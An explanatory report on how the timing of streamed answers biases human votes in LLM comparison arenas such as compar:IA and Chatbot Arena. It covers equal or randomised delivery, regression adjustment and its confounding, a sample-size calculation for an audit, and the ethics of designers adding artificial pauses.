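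In a live conversation, the interface can hold back both answers until both are complete, as Chi and colleagues did in Copilot Arena. Waiting for the slower model is bearable for code suggestions that take a second or two. On compar:IA, the median visitor would have had nothing to read for 26 seconds, and people who gave up wouldn't have voted. If gradual text helps people read, showing two full pages at once could also make both answers harder to judge, so the votes would be less informative even though the comparison would still be fair.

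Streaming both answers on the same schedule shortens the blank wait. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that could do this, built for an experiment with delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds. The server stored the model's output in a buffer, released the first token at the assigned time and then released another every 40 milliseconds. An arena could run two such buffers with the same settings.

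A buffer works only while there is text in it. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens a second and the screen displays 25. A 500-token answer takes 25 seconds to write but only 20 to display, so the display has to start at least five seconds after the model does, or it will run out of text and stall. The answer's length isn't known in advance, so the delay needs a generous margin. For a reasoning model the margin has to be much larger, because no part of the answer enters the buffer until the reasoning ends.

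Under a shared schedule, longer answers still finish later. At 25 tokens a second, a 250-token answer takes 10 seconds to appear and a 500-token answer takes 20. Because finishing time depends entirely on length, researchers could not distinguish a reaction to finishing time from a preference for long answers. The compar:IA estimates suggest that this reaction is small. Holding both answers until both are complete would remove the timing difference.

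If delivery is truly identical, it adds neither bias nor noise to a pairwise comparison, but the votes also provide no evidence about how raters react to differences in delay. A company that has always equalised delivery therefore can't tell whether it needed to, and one that has just started can't use the new votes to correct its old ones.

### Assigning the delay at random

Alternatively, the software could randomly choose which answer in each pair to delay, with equal probability. Over many votes, the delay would affect long answers as often as short ones, and each model as often as its rivals. A reward model would then have no feature of the text to associate with the delay. The delay would still add noise, so the company would need more votes to determine which of two answers labellers prefer.

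The random delay has to replace the natural ones. If a reasoning model takes 30 seconds longer than the other model and the software adds 10 seconds to a random side, the reasoning model is still 20 or 40 seconds slower in every pair. The software therefore has to buffer both answers first, so raters wait at least as long as they would with a shared schedule. Random delay is worse than equal delivery as a permanent policy, but it lets researchers measure the effect of delay, so it is most useful for a limited period.

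### Adjusting for recorded times

A company can also let answers arrive at their natural speed and then subtract the estimated effect of delay. Arenas already do something similar for writing style, using a method called style control. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in the post *Does style matter?*, and Arena still uses it.

Style control is a logistic regression of the same form as Scale AI's ranking formula. Each model's score is one coefficient, and each way in which the two answers differ has another. LMSYS measures the difference in a feature, such as the number of tokens or bold phrases, as

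$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the amounts in the two answers. (LMSYS also rescales each $z$ so that the effects are comparable.) Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. If long answers win more often than the models' scores predict, the regression assigns the excess to length, and wordy models get lower scores.

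When LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, but it was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, so the estimate for one feature depends heavily on which others are in the formula. LMSYS also warns that an unmeasured cause, such as step-by-step working on a reasoning question, could make an answer both longer and better, and says that randomised trials are needed.

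Adding the delay as one more feature is easy, but it is hazardous because a delay reflects the length of the answer, the difficulty of the question and the model that wrote it. Suppose raters don't care about delays at all. A reasoning model and an ordinary one are equally good on easy questions, where the reasoning model takes five seconds longer. On hard questions it takes 40 seconds longer and wins 70% of the votes because its answers are better. If half the questions are hard, it wins 60% overall. The regression has one score gap, $r$, and one effect per second of delay, $\gamma$, to fit both results:

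$$r + 5\gamma = 0, \qquad r + 40\gamma = 0.85$$

The solution is $\gamma = 0.024$ and $r = -0.12$. After the adjustment, the reasoning model ranks below the ordinary one and is predicted to win 47% of the votes at equal speed, even though its answers were never worse and were often better. The regression wrongly attributes to delay the votes that the reasoning model won by giving better answers to hard questions.

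Real rankings also depend on what else the formula includes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists each model's rank under different adjustments.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Loading time, length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 |

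With all three adjustments, Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking falls one place instead of five. Outsiders can't check which result is closer to the truth, because Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind its rankings.

An adjusted ranking can look more sensible without being more accurate. compar:IA adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether controlling for formatting brought the site's rankings closer to seven measures of capability that don't use arena votes. With the control, agreement was slightly weaker on all seven, though no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which would also be sensible when adjusting for delay.

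### Recording what the rater saw

Any adjustment for delay requires knowing what happened on the rater's screen, which can be hard to reconstruct. For compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues' description of the display differs from the code, and because of the server fault, the code for replays differs from what visitors saw.

The server's timings show how fast the replays were, but not when the page displayed the first words of either answer or when the last words reached the visitor's browser. A replay on one side also shortened the recorded time of the new answer beside it by about 14%, so the two sides' timings were connected.

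On 12 October 2026, the developers merged a fix that stopped one slow model from holding up other visitors and let each answer stream at its own pace. Two answers recorded as taking 20 seconds, one from September and one from November, may therefore have looked different on screen. Anyone who combines the two periods should analyse them separately first. The exact date when visitors first saw the change is uncertain, because the public code shows only when the developers merged it.

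The browser can record when the rater sent the prompt, when the first words of each answer became visible, when each answer finished and when the rater voted. Using the browser's clock for all of these times avoids having to match it to the server's. The log should also include replays, visible reasoning, the software version and whether the page was in view, because a rater who switched to another tab during a 40-second wait didn't see the answer being produced.

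### A small audit

A company could run a temporary experiment to measure how delay affects its own raters' votes. The software would buffer both answers and show them on the same schedule, except that one, chosen at random, would start 10 seconds late. Raters would vote as usual. If the delay has no effect, the delayed answer should win half of the decisive votes, however unequal the models are, because the better answer is delayed as often as the worse one.

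The number of decisive votes needed depends on the delayed answer's true win share, $p$:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Delayed answer's true win share | Effect in log-odds | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
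| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 190 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 30 |

The required number of votes is the same if the delay lowers the win share, so detecting a share of 48% also takes about 4,900. Detecting an effect as large as the replay penalty on compar:IA, about 25 points, would take only about 30 votes. A small pilot can therefore rule out an effect that large before the company decides whether to pay for more precision.

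On compar:IA, about a quarter of the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied ended in a decisive vote, so collecting 4,900 votes there would take about 20,000 conversations, or roughly a month of the site's traffic. If the delay doubled the time one of the two answers took, estimates from the site imply that visitors would ask about 120 fewer second questions, out of roughly 4,600.

The audit would be shorter if the ballot produced fewer ties. FlagEval-Arena lets visitors say whether an answer is better or much better. Zheng and colleagues found that 15% of its votes were ties, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. They think the extra options are the most likely reason, although the two sites also have different visitors.

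The audit takes longer when contractors vote many times, because some people mind waiting more than others and so one person's votes aren't independent. If each contractor votes 50 times and the correlation between a contractor's votes for the delayed side is 0.02, the company needs about twice as many votes as it would if the votes were independent. It should also count every vote according to the delay the software assigned, even if a slow connection made the real delay longer. Leaving out contractors with slow connections could make the remaining votes unrepresentative.

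If the 4,900 votes split evenly, the 95% interval would run from 48.6% to 51.4%, so the company could rule out all but a very small average effect of a 10-second delay on its own raters. The delay could still help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, and checking each kind of question with the same precision would take 4,900 votes apiece. Leaving some pairs undelayed would also show whether the delay makes raters abandon comparisons or declare fewer ties.

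If the audit does find an effect, the company can use it to correct older votes that have reliable timings. Let $b$ be the measured effect and $d$ the delay of each answer. The reward model's training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + b\,(d_c - d_r)\big)$$

Unlike Scale AI's adjustment, this one takes $b$ from random delays, so $b$ doesn't include the effect of slow models giving better answers to hard questions. For example, if slower answers won 60% of the older votes and the effect of their delay, estimated from the audit, was 0.08 in log-odds, the reward model would have to fit a win rate of only 58%. This assumes that earlier raters reacted to delays as current ones do. An audit of 10-second delays is also weak evidence about one-minute delays, so the company should test more than one length.

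### Telling readers that software sets the pace

The best way to equalise delivery depends on why raters prefer text that appears gradually. If they are impressed by apparent effort, showing both complete answers at once does no harm. If gradual text is easier to follow, raters will judge better when both answers stream at a readable pace.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer gradually unfolding text because they infer that the model put in more effort. Everyone would see the same answer on the same overall schedule, but some readers would see it unfold at a readable pace, while others would see most of it appear in a burst at the end. The researchers would tell half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If unfolding text had a smaller advantage among those readers, that would suggest inferred effort plays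 a role, but only if they found the text as comfortable to read as the other readers did.

Before asking for an overall judgement, the researchers would also ask readers how likely a specific claim in the answer is to be correct. The researchers would know whether the claim was true. Voters on compar:IA called replayed answers incorrect more often. This question would show whether delivery changes what people believe or only the reasons they give for a vote.

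The experiment would need many more people than a test of the basic effect. Suppose unfolding text won 75% of votes among uninformed readers and 62.5% among informed ones. Detecting that difference would take about 430 votes, compared with 30 to distinguish 75% from an even split. Some readers may also forget or disbelieve what the researchers told them, so the researchers should finish by asking readers what they thought determined the pace. If the explanation does remove the effect, a sentence on the rater's screen would be a very simple control.

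### Adding delay to raise ratings

Some developers may want to use the effect instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately delay answers, because people found the two-second answers less thoughtful.

Tan and colleagues also raise an ethical problem. Users can't check how long a model really needed, so a pause designed to look like thinking may lead them to trust an answer more than it deserves. The paper cites a classification of deceptive designs that calls this "performative deliberation", and suggests that novices may be more easily misled than experts. In healthcare or finance, the delay could also do harm by wasting time.

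The best defence of an artificial pause is that it can help the user. Tan and colleagues cite research in which modest delays made people reflect more and rely less on automated advice. Even then, designers can usually get the same benefit honestly, for example by asking people, while they wait, what they expect the answer to include. Tan and colleagues recommend telling users when a designer has chosen the pace to influence them, or giving users control over the pace.

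Chen and colleagues argue that their results don't support adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful, since slower answers had no detectable advantage in votes and led to fewer follow-up questions. They are more open to replaying stored answers at a readable pace, but want experiments to show whether this helps users or only raises their opinion of the answer. A test of what people understood and remembered could settle that question, but ratings can't.

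A company that trains on its users' ratings also has a selfish reason to avoid artificial pauses, because any extra thumbs-up the pauses cause will count in the data as approval of the text.

Holding back the faster answer to make a comparison fair also adds delay. Although this delay isn't meant to favour either model, it takes up raters' time, and contractors on a fixed fee per task should be paid for the wait. Before an audit, the company can tell raters that the timing of answers may vary without revealing which answers it delays.
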